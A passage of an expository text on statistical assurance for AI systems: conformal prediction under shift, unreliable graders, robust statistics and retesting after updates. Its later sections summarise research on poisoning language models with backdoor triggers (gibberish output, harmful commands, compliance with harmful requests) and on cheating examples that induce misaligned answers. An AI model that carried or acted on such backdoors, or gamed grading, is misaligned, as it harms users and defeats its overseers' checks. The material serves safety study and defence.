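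The answers to one prompt may depend on each other in any way, but the prompts have to be independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee also has a margin of error. With probability $1-\delta$, coverage falls short of its target by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\ln\frac1\delta},$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration prompts and $\gamma$ is the largest weight. In the best case, with $\gamma=1$, 10,000 prompts and $\delta=5\%$, the shortfall is at most 4.6 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees 85.4%. If $\gamma$ is 10, it guarantees only 65%. Getting the margin down to one in 10,000 would take at least 2.1 billion prompts.

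### Labels from a proxy grader

All these methods require labels showing which calibration cases were failures. In factuality filtering, a model provides those labels, and Davidov and colleagues count an answer as unsafe if an auditing model classifies it that way. Cheung and colleagues, who use model-generated labels for some of their data, state that their method controls risk relative to the annotations.

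The true failure rate can be much higher than the rate in the grader's labels. It is at most that rate plus the share of all cases in which the grader passes a failure. Suppose the company calibrates to one failure in 10,000 conversations, but the grader wrongly passes a harmful reply in one conversation in 1,000. The true rate could then be 11 in 10,000, or 11,000 harmful conversations a day instead of 1,000.

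A grader's errors may also be related to the calibration data. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* argues that inferred feedback and learned evaluators can introduce dependencies that invalidate a certificate, so that a system looks certified while breaking its safety constraints. Such a dependency could arise if a company trained its grader on some of the conversations it later used for calibration. The grader would be more accurate on those conversations than on new ones, so the calibration cases would no longer be exchangeable with the next case.

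The remedy is to have people label at least a random part of the calibration set. They would have to label at least 9,999 cases to get a limit of one in 10,000 from human labels alone.

### When the mix of inputs changes in a known way

Suppose the company opens its assistant to clinics, and medical questions rise from 0.1% of the traffic to 10%. Statisticians call this covariate shift if only the mix of questions has changed and the assistant handles each kind as before. Tibshirani and colleagues correct for it by giving each calibration case a weight $w(x)$, the frequency of input $x$ in the new traffic divided by its frequency in the old. A medical question in the calibration set gets a weight of 100, and any other question gets about 0.9.

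The threshold is then a weighted version of the earlier one. Calibration case $i$ counts for a share

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x_{\text{new}})}$$

of the total. The new case has a share too, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated shares reach $1-\alpha$.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test cases on average. When they resampled the test data so that some conditions became more common, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%.

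The repair costs data, because a few heavy cases dominate the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the clinic example, 30 of the 30,000 calibration conversations would have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be only about 2,800. Coverage in the noise experiment likewise varied more between repetitions after weighting.

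Weighting cannot make up for missing cases either. If infant-dose questions rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, they also get a weight of 100, but the sample probably contains none. When such a question arrives, it carries about 0.33% of the total weight. For any error limit stricter than one in 300, the threshold is infinite, so the set contains every possible answer. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the set gives no information about which answer is right.

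The experiment used the true weights. In practice the company would have to estimate them, and the guarantee does not cover errors in the estimates.

### When nobody knows how the inputs have changed

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage conformal prediction can lose when exchangeability fails in an unknown way. They give each calibration case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance to reflect how far the analyst trusts it. Ordinary conformal prediction sets every weight to 1. The result is

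$$\text{lost coverage}\ \le\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}.$$

The quantity $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole list of scores before and after swapping the new case with calibration case $i$. It is zero for exchangeable data. If the cases are independent, it is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped cases.

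Only changes in the scores affect coverage. If users start greeting the assistant in a new way and this doesn't change the scores, coverage stays the same.

A small shift does little damage to a 90% target. If the new traffic is at a distance of 1% from the old, the bound allows a loss of about two percentage points, which leaves coverage of at least 88%. The same shift ruins a guarantee of at most one miss in 10,000, because the bound rises from 1,000 misses a day to about 200,000. When all the calibration cases come from a single distribution, the argument used earlier to compare tests with real use halves the loss to one percentage point, but no method can improve on that without more information about the shift. If 1% of the new traffic is of a kind that always scores above the threshold, the company will actually have about 101,000 misses a day.

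Keeping the loss below one in 10,000 would require a weighted average distance that is also below about one in 10,000. No company could confirm that, for the same reason that nobody can confirm such a small distance between tests and real use.

The weights help when the analyst expects gradual drift and can trust recent cases more. Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past. In data on electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for long periods, while the weighted version stayed close to the target. If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights do not reduce coverage, although they can make the sets larger. But for a limit of one in 10,000, the weights must sum to at least 9,999, so the company cannot rely on only its last few hundred conversations.

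Cauchois and colleagues, cited in Gibbs and Candès's *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), take another approach. They pick a threshold that is safe for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. This approach has the same problem with rare failures. If the stated total variation distance is 1%, no finite threshold can guarantee a miss rate below 1%, because the 1% of traffic that has changed might all score above it.

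### Correcting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès themselves make no assumption about where the data come from. Their method checks after each prediction whether the set contained the right answer, and adjusts the level $\alpha_t$ that it uses to choose the next threshold:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

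After $T$ predictions, the share of misses satisfies

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

for any sequence of data whatever. The proof depends on the level never getting far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set contains every answer, so the next prediction cannot miss and the level goes up. If it rises above 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction must miss and the level goes down. The total change in the level is $\gamma$ times the sum of all the differences $\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t$. Since that total is limited, the average difference has to shrink as $T$ grows.

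Gibbs and Candès tried the method on daily share-price volatility, with a coverage target of 90%. They examined 12 stocks and presented four for which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that chance would produce.

For rare failures, the method can meet its target average miss rate and still be useless. Suppose the chat company sets a target of one miss in 10,000 and keeps the step size of 0.005. The bound guarantees an average within one in 10,000 of the target after about two million conversations, or five hours of traffic. But a single miss when $\alpha_t$ is at the target pushes it so far below zero that the sets contain every category for about the next 9,800 conversations. A step size of 0.00001 avoids such jumps, but the same guarantee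 then takes a billion conversations, or 100 days.

Angelopoulos and colleagues report that this instability is general. With a constant step size, the probability of coverage swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, even if the data are independent draws from one distribution. Shrinking the steps over time can remove the swings if the scoring rule also converges, but it makes the method slower to react to a later change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but the analyst can read them as bounds on coverage only by assuming that the probability of coverage changes smoothly with the level.

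A long-run average also counts all errors equally. A target of one miss in 10,000 allows the company 1,000 misses a day, which may all come in the same hour or all concern doses for infants. If one of them helps someone build a biological weapon, the method responds only after the harm has happened, by making its next sets larger so that the average returns to its target.

### Monitoring with few or unreliable labels

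The adaptive update also requires someone to check after every conversation whether the prediction was right. Two groups have tried to make it work with less feedback.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for deciding when a language model should say "I don't know", using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. The method controls the share of wrong answers among those the model does give, and the guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each question after seeing all the earlier answers. The number of wrong answers above the permitted share grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions. For an assistant that answers everything, reducing this excess to one in 10,000 answers would take at least 100 million rated answers, or ten days of the chat assistant's traffic with a rating from every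 user. A rating is also only a proxy for correctness, since a parent who believes a wrong dose may well click thumbs-up.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, August 2026) studies a safety monitor that gets no feedback on its own decisions. For each prompt, the monitor either returns a set of categories or refers the prompt to a person, and it receives the correct category only when it refers the prompt. It refers prompts at random and uses those labels to estimate how every possible threshold would have performed.

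They trained a small classifier on ordinary prompts to tell safe prompts from 13 kinds of risky ones. Then they ran the monitor on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 prompts rewritten to disguise a harmful request. The classifier's accuracy was 78.5% on the ordinary prompts and 59.1% on the rewritten ones. With labels for about 5% of the prompts, the monitor did nearly as well as the method of Gibbs and Candès, which used every label.

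But the sets were still large and coverage was modest. In one typical setting, the sets for rewritten prompts contained an average of three of the 14 categories. If "safe" is among the three, the company still doesn't know whether to answer. The monitor gave a set containing the right category for 72% of the rewritten prompts, with each referral counted as a miss. The guaranteed minimum was about 48%. The gap between the target and the guarantee shrinks with the cube root of the number of prompts, so reducing it to one in 10,000 would take about 36,000 years of the chat assistant's traffic.

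The guarantee also applies only if the list of prompts is fixed before the monitor starts. An opponent may know everything about the classifier when writing the list, but the guarantee no longer applies if they change the list after seeing what the monitor lets through.

### Models that follow other models

A language model's scores can change even when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They showed the models the same questions again with an invented conversation in which several other models gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other models all gave the right answer, it rose to about 94%.

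Hu and Su illustrate the mechanism with made-up numbers. Calibration sets the threshold at 0.42, so the prediction set contains every answer to which the model gives at least that probability. When the model answers alone, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, so the set includes it. After reading the others' answers, the model gives the correct answer 0.25 and a wrong one 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong one.

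Coverage fell further on some questions than it did on average. For a combined predictor that pooled the four models, Hu and Su found that coverage fell from 87% to 47% on the tenth of the questions whose correct answers had only just made it into the set. An attacker could exploit this without knowing the correct answers. When Hu and Su attacked only the 10% of questions on which the predictor was least confident, coverage on those fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell from 90% to 86%. A company that monitored only overall coverage might miss the larger drop.

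Some systems act on an answer if it is the only one in the set, and otherwise ask a person. When the invented conversation changed the pooled predictor's answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, the figure was 71%.

The usual corrections for distribution shift do not help here. Weighting compares how often each question occurs in calibration and in use, and since the questions are the same, every weight is 1. The company could count the other models' messages as part of the input, but an attacker who writes those messages can change them, so there is no fixed frequency to compare. Separate calibration for each model left three of the four well below target, at 61%, 72% and 74%, while Gemma-9B stayed at 90%.

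Recalibrating on questions that came with the misleading conversation restored coverage to 90%, but only by enlarging the sets from an average of 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers. A system that acts on its own only when the set contains a single answer would then have done so on 3.6% of the questions, compared with 44.6% without any pressure. The company would also have to know in advance what kind of pressure to calibrate for.

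These were small open models answering multiple-choice questions, and the size of the effect varied greatly among them. Hu and Su found that a developer can predict much of that variation by measuring how often a model abandons its answer when others disagree. A model's confidence when answering alone did not predict it. Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident of the models they tested, but its coverage fell to 63% under pressure.

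## Robust statistics and corrupted data

Conformal prediction needs correct labels in its calibration set, and the failure-free bound needs correct grades on the 30,000 conversations. Some of those records may be wrong because a grader clicked the wrong button, a logging program garbled a file, or someone deliberately altered the results. Robust statistics limits how far bad records can move a conclusion, even if nobody knows which records are bad.

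Suppose the company times ten of its assistant's replies, and they take 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 seconds. A logging error then changes one or two of the 4s to 400. The trimmed mean in this table leaves out the highest and lowest values and averages the other eight.

| Summary | Correct data | One 400 | Two 400s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 43.6 | 83.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 4 | 4.25 | 53.75 |
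| Median | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of records that someone would have to change to move the estimate as far as they liked. With ten records, it is 10% for the mean, 20% for this trimmed mean and 50% for the median. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 work. A limit near 50% is natural, because once bad records outnumber good ones, nothing in the data shows which group is which.

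The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination. Let $T(P)$ be the estimate for data with distribution $P$, and mix in a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of records that all have the value $x$. The influence of $x$ is the resulting change in the estimate, divided by that share:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{T\bigl((1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon\,\delta_x\bigr)-T(P)}{\varepsilon},$$

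where $\delta_x$ puts all its probability on $x$. For the mean this is $x$ minus the true mean, which grows without limit. For the median of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it is 1.25 for every value above the centre, so an absurd value pulls no harder than a slightly high one. Some estimates are "redescending", which means that the influence of a value falls back to zero as it becomes more extreme.

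### Errors that more data cannot remove

In Peter Huber's contamination model of 1964, the records come from a mixture,

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q,$$

where $P$ is the distribution of good records, $\varepsilon$ is the share of contamination, and $Q$ can be anything. An opponent may choose $Q$ but does not see the good records and can only add to them. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, also describes strong contamination, in which the opponent inspects all $n$ good records and then replaces any $\varepsilon n$ of them.

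For data from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the median's error under strong contamination is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\varepsilon.$$

More data shrinks only the first term. If 10% of the records are bad and all of them are very high, the median moves up by 0.14. Chance adds an error of about 0.013 with 10,000 records and 0.001 with a million, but the shift of 0.14 remains. No estimate can avoid an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, because an opponent who controls a fixed share of the records can make data from one bell curve look exactly like data from another with a slightly different centre.

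The width of a confidence interval also depends on whether the analyst knows $\varepsilon$. According to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024), the best valid interval for the centre of a bell curve is exponentially wider when the share of contamination is unknown. Even if every record is good, the width of this interval shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. Halving its width at 1,000 records would take a trillion records, compared with 4,000 for an ordinary interval.

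Records often contain many values, such as the thousands of numbers that represent a document inside a language model. Until 2016, robust averages for such data either took impractically long to compute or had an error that grew quickly with the number of values per record. Two groups, one of which included Kamath, then found fast methods with much smaller errors. These methods rely on the fact that a few bad records can shift the average noticeably only if they lie far out in some direction, which also increases the spread of the data in that direction. An algorithm can look for excess spread and remove or discount the records that cause it.

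### Thirty doubtful grades

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the chat company's records may have been altered or misgraded in any way. In the worst case, 30 of the 30,000 records that appear clean were harmful conversations. The 95% upper bound for 30 failures is about one in 740, or 13,600 harmful conversations a day. Even with an unlimited number of records that appear clean, the bound would fall only to one in 1,000, which is ten times the original bound of one in 10,000.

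This assumption is harsher than assuming that the grader misses a certain share of the harmful conversations, because here every error might have fallen on a harmful one. Even a single altered record could weaken the bound as much as one observed failure. To be 95% sure that fewer than three of the 30,000 grades are wrong, the company would have to recheck about 19,000 of them at random and find no mistakes.

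Added records do far less damage to a count of zero. If 30 of the 30,000 records are added fakes, the other 29,970 are genuine and clean, so the bound hardly changes. If half were fakes, the bound would double to one in 5,000. Someone can hide a real failure only by deleting or rewriting records, not by adding clean ones, and a fake failure would have made the count higher than zero. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, show that after a count of zero under Huber's model, the upper bound still shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as long as the contamination is below half, even if the analyst doesn't know the exact share.

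The result is different if the log contains failures. Cho and colleagues consider data in which 10% of the records are failures. The true failure rate could be 10% with no contamination, or zero with every failure planted, and the data would be the same. If the analyst cannot rule out 10% contamination, a valid interval must include both rates, so it is at least ten percentage points wide however many records there are. A safety claim needs only the upper end of the interval, which added failures can only raise. But a company could not dismiss its failures as fakes from the data alone.

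### Unreliable graders, flipped labels and mixed sources

For yes-or-no grades, the median is a majority vote. If each of five graders independently misses 10% of harmful conversations, the majority misses only 0.9%. The gain is smaller if the graders all find the same conversations hard to judge, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers had trouble with the same inputs. One grader who clicks at random, or even two who lie, cannot decide the result unless enough of the others vote the same way.

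Pooled ratings are more fragile when two options are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. Removing two of the 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. On another set of comparisons, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The removed votes were the most influential ones, and removing two at random would almost certainly not have changed the top model. A company that picks the "safer" of two models by such a vote could run the same check to see how few votes its choice depends on.

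Developers also train models on preferences. A person reads two replies to a prompt and marks the better one, and a training method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the model more likely to produce replies like it. Some of the labels are the wrong way round. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that DPO and four of its variants are not redescending, so even the most implausible flipped label keeps some influence on the model. Their own version multiplies each label's effect on training by

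$$\sigma^{\gamma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the probability that the model itself gives to the label and $\gamma$ is usually 2. A label that the model considers 90% probable keeps 81% of its effect, while one it considers 5% probable keeps 0.25%.

To test this, Fujisawa and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in several datasets. One dataset had 18,000 messages in 35 languages. After flipping 40% of its training labels, they used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare the model's replies with the dataset's preferred ones. The model won 64.7% of the comparisons, compared with 60.2% after ordinary DPO. The method can also be used to find suspicious labels. In a test on 10,000 pairs of film-review texts, again with 40% flipped, 93% of the pairs it flagged had really been flipped, but it put the share of wrong labels at only 24%. Setting $\gamma$ to 6 raised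 that estimate to 41%, but lowered the share of flagged pairs that had really been flipped to 83%.

The method depends on wrong labels having low probability under a model that has learned from the correct ones. This holds well for randomly flipped labels. But if most annotators share a mistaken belief, such as that a certain drug is safe for infants, the model will assign high probability to their wrong labels, and the few correct ones will lose their influence.

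Data may also come from several sources of known but unequal quality. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each record its own probability of being corrupt. For averages of bounded quantities, the best achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor,

$$\min_t\left(\frac{1}{N(t)}+t^2\right),$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of records whose probability of corruption is at most $t$. Suppose the company has 1,000 grades from experts, each with a 1% chance of being corrupt, and 100,000 from casual workers, each with a 10% chance. The expression is 0.0011 for the experts' grades alone and 0.01 for all of them together, so the company may do best to ignore the 100,000. If it had only 50 expert grades, using everything would be better.

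Publishers often filter a dataset once for many users. In *LARP*, Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025) found that sharing one filter reduces accuracy somewhat compared with a separate filter for each user, because methods that tolerate bad records need less filtering than others.

### When the outlier is the failure

*Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) describes the general strategy of most robust procedures as identifying outlying cases and reducing their weight. This is sensible if the typical case is what matters. But suppose the 400-second reply happened because the assistant got stuck in a loop, not because of a logging error. The median of 4 seconds would still describe the usual reply correctly, but it would hide the only reply that needed attention.

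Robust estimates can miss rare harms entirely. If the company records each conversation as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, the median is 0 unless at least half the conversations do harm. A trimmed mean that discards the highest 0.1% of the 30,000 values would delete up to 30 harmful conversations. The estimated failure rate could therefore be zero for an assistant that does harm 10,000 times a day.

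Majority votes have the same weakness. Suppose four graders find nothing wrong with an answer about an infant's medicine, but the fifth, a paediatrician, notices that the dose is ten times too high. The vote is four to one for "harmless". A robust method cannot distinguish the expert from a careless grader, because both disagree with the rest.

Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong in Anthropic's HH preference dataset, which developers widely use to train models to be helpful and harmless. Removing the suspicious pairs improved the results of every training method they tried. Many of the removed examples they read concerned requests that a model should refuse, where both replies gave the information and the labels were inconsistent. Removing such pairs may well be right, since a model learns little about refusing from a preference between two harmful replies.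 But these pairs also bear most directly on safety, and an overall win rate doesn't show whether the model became better or worse at refusing.

A company can avoid much of this by using robust methods to sort records for review rather than to discard them. A person then reads the records with the least weight first.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in a language model's training data to change how the model behaves, does not always become harder as the training set grows. The contamination models imply that it should, because they measure corruption as a share of the data, and the same number of planted documents makes up a smaller share of a larger training set.

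Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish. Planting 100 documents failed to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack had needed the same share of the data at every size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

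The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. The backdoor in these experiments made a model comply with harmful requests. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests of ability.

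A model can keep a good average in this way because it learns different behaviour for different inputs. In a mean, every record contributes to the same number, so millions of good records outweigh 250 bad ones. But clean documents that never contain the trigger provide no evidence about what should follow it. The documents that do contain it are 100% contaminated, which is above any breakdown point. A limit on contamination in the whole dataset therefore does not usefully limit contamination in a small part of it. A filter that looks for records that shift the overall average may find nothing. A random sample of ordinary traffic will probably miss the behaviour because the trigger is rare, but whoever planted it can use it at will.

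Souly and colleagues found the near-constant number of poisoned documents by testing simple behaviours in models that are small by current standards. They did not test whether backdoors planted in early training would survive later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test whether a backdoor survives later training, using a more complex behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the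 smallest. On ordinary ability tests before the clean training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and an unpoisoned one 58.3%, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning.

The backdoor weakened sharply when Hu and colleagues used less poison. With the less effective trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 20.0% of prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the training data, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. They trained one model at each level and attribute the small rise to chance. Even the lowest level amounted to 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed, so a few hundred are not enough for every behaviour. But the experiment doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters more, because all the models had the same amount of training data and the two fell together.

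In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) varied the share of poisoned examples while keeping their number fixed, and found that adding clean data can strengthen the poison's effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. After this training, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists, written by a copy without the German instruction from prompts without the name, which cut the poisoned share from 100% to under 5%. With this mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

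Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. In the poisoned examples, the name always appears together with the number task, so training can link German to either one. It tends to pick the task, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary questions don't involve that task. The clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples of the same kind, the share of the trait that carries over to questions containing the name is

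$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+n_c)},$$

where $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, $L$ rises from 3% with no clean examples to 76% with 100,000. They chose these values to show the shape of the curve, so the closeness to 72% is not evidence for the explanation.

The effect has limits. When general instruction data replaced the clean lists, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists, it took about 500 poisoned ones to make it answer in German. Very strong dilution weakened the effect again. The experiments also covered only small models.

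Clarke and colleagues found a similar result with a more worrying trait. They trained the model on examples of cheating on tasks, each under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when that instruction was present. When 80% of a training set of the same size was clean, the figure was 15.7% with that instruction and near the untrained model's level with a normal one. An auditor who tested the cheating examples by training a model on them alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

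## Systems that change after they are tested

Clarke and colleagues changed how a model answered questions about Michael with an ordinary round of further training. Companies routinely train their models further, but nearly every calculation so far rests on the assumption that the system in use is the one that was tested.

The most obvious change is new weights, but the chat company can also rewrite its assistant's standing instructions, connect it to a tool that issues refunds, or replace a filter. If the assistant stores information about users, its inputs change with every conversation even when the software stays the same. Users' behavior can also change. Parents who have had twenty good answers may not check the twenty-first, so a constant rate of wrong doses can injure more infants.

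Lee and colleagues propose tools that update the safety case after every round of design or testing. These tools need a record of which version produced each result, and Salako and Muhammad suggest logging the software version with every decision.

### Adding up clean records

Under the strictest rule, test results count only for the version that produced them. Suppose the company releases a new version every week, grades 30,000 conversations from each, and finds no failures all year. The bound on the current version's failure rate is still one in 10,000 under this rule. Pooling the year's 1.56 million conversations gives a bound of one in 520,000, which looks 52 times better.

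The pooled figure is a valid bound on a different quantity. If version $v$ has failure rate $p_v$, the chance that the whole year's record is clean is about

$$e^{-30{,}000\,(p_1+p_2+\dots+p_{52})}.$$

If 52 successive versions of a system are each tested on 30,000 conversations, the probability of seeing no failures at all falls below 5% when the 52 failure rates add up to more than one in 10,000. A record with no failures therefore limits their sum to one in 10,000 and their average to one in 520,000, with 95% confidence. But the latest version could account for the whole sum, so its bound is no tighter than the one from its own 30,000 conversations. Using the older records to tighten that bound requires an assumption about how the versions are related.

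### Reliability growth

Reliability growth models assume that repairs help. Testers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again, and the model extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini give results for a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22 |
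| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 71 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the mean time to failure grew 3.7-fold and the total testing time nearly twelvefold. If that pattern continued, another tenfold increase in the mean time to failure would bring the total testing time to about 80 times what it is so far. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk.

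Most of these models assume that every repair works, or average out the occasional setback. Adding repairs that do nothing is easy, but repairs that introduce new faults are much harder to model, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the damage such a repair could do. The problem is worse for a language model, because training it to avoid one bad answer can alter its answers to unrelated questions.

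A good trend also doesn't show that the latest update is safe. Zhao and colleagues note that a growth model's forecast just after an update is the same whether or not the update was disastrous, and changes only when the next failure comes surprisingly early. They consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests of self-driving cars, but not for deciding whether a car is safe enough.

### How much more testing after a failure

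A more cautious assumption is that a repair makes no difference. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) uses this assumption to work out how long to retest a reactor protection system after it fails and engineers repair the fault. The system had to pass about 4,600 demands without a failure.

The regulator proposed treating the repaired system as new and setting the same test again. This gives the system no credit for earlier successes, but it also doesn't count the failure against it, even if the failure came early. Littlewood and Wright instead count every demand since testing began. With a uniform prior, being 99% sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes 4,602 demands with no failures or 6,635 with one. The repaired version therefore has to pass 6,634 more demands if the failure came on the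 first demand, 5,635 if it came on the 1,000th, and 2,033 if it came on the 4,602nd.

To show with 95% confidence that the chat assistant's failure rate is below one in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 conversations with no failures or about 47,400 with one. If graders find a harmful conversation at number 5,000, the company needs about 42,400 more conversations without a failure after the repair.

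Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter version that sets a target for future performance, such as being 99% sure that the next 46 demands will all succeed. For a system that runs continuously, the probability of no failures in the next $t_0$ hours, after $j$ failures in $t$ hours, is

$$\left(\frac{t}{t+t_0}\right)^{j+1}.$$

One failure changes the exponent from 1 to 2, which roughly doubles the total testing time required. The required number of demands also roughly doubles, from 4,602 to 9,229. Even if the failure comes on the last planned demand, the next test must be slightly longer than the original.

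These rules give no credit for removing a fault, because nobody can say how much that fault contributed to the failure rate. But they also don't account for repairs that do harm. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge this gap and say that a model that closed it would require even more testing.

### Believing that an update does no harm

Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, and then apply conservative Bayesian inference. In the earlier self-driving example, an assessor who was 90% sure that a car was a hundred times safer than a human driver needed 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it was at least as safe as one. Suppose the company then updates the car, and the assessor wants the same assurance about the new version:

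| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of one percentage point adds 19 million miles to the required driving. With a doubt of 20 points, the assessor would do better to disregard the old version, if they could defend the same 90% belief about the new one, because 69 million miles would then be enough. The worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is that the old car was very safe and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver. Driving the old car further cannot provide evidence against that possibility.

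Zhao and colleagues suggest that simulated driving before each release and a growing library of regression tests (checks that what worked before still works) could support a belief that an update does no harm. For a chat assistant, that belief would have to cover each kind of harm separately, because some failures became more common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and others became rarer.

A company that can't defend such a belief can still limit the damage by releasing the update in stages. If a product handles ten million conversations a day and a bad version does harm in one in 1,000, sending that version 0.1% of the traffic reduces the harmful conversations from 10,000 a day to ten. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of staged release called "confidence bootstrapping", in which the evidence from each stage determines how much the system may operate in the next.

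Releasing a new version in stages lets the company stop after a failure while few people are using that version. It does not make a failure less likely over a given number of conversations.

### Regrading only what changed

An update may leave most replies unchanged. Suppose the company runs both the old and new versions on a fresh random sample of 30,000 requests, treating each as a one-reply conversation. A program compares the replies and finds that they differ materially for 600 requests, or 2%. Graders read only the replies to those 600 and find no harm.

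If a new reply is harmful, either it differs from the old reply or the old one was harmful too. Hence

$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+P(\text{reply changed and harmful}).$$

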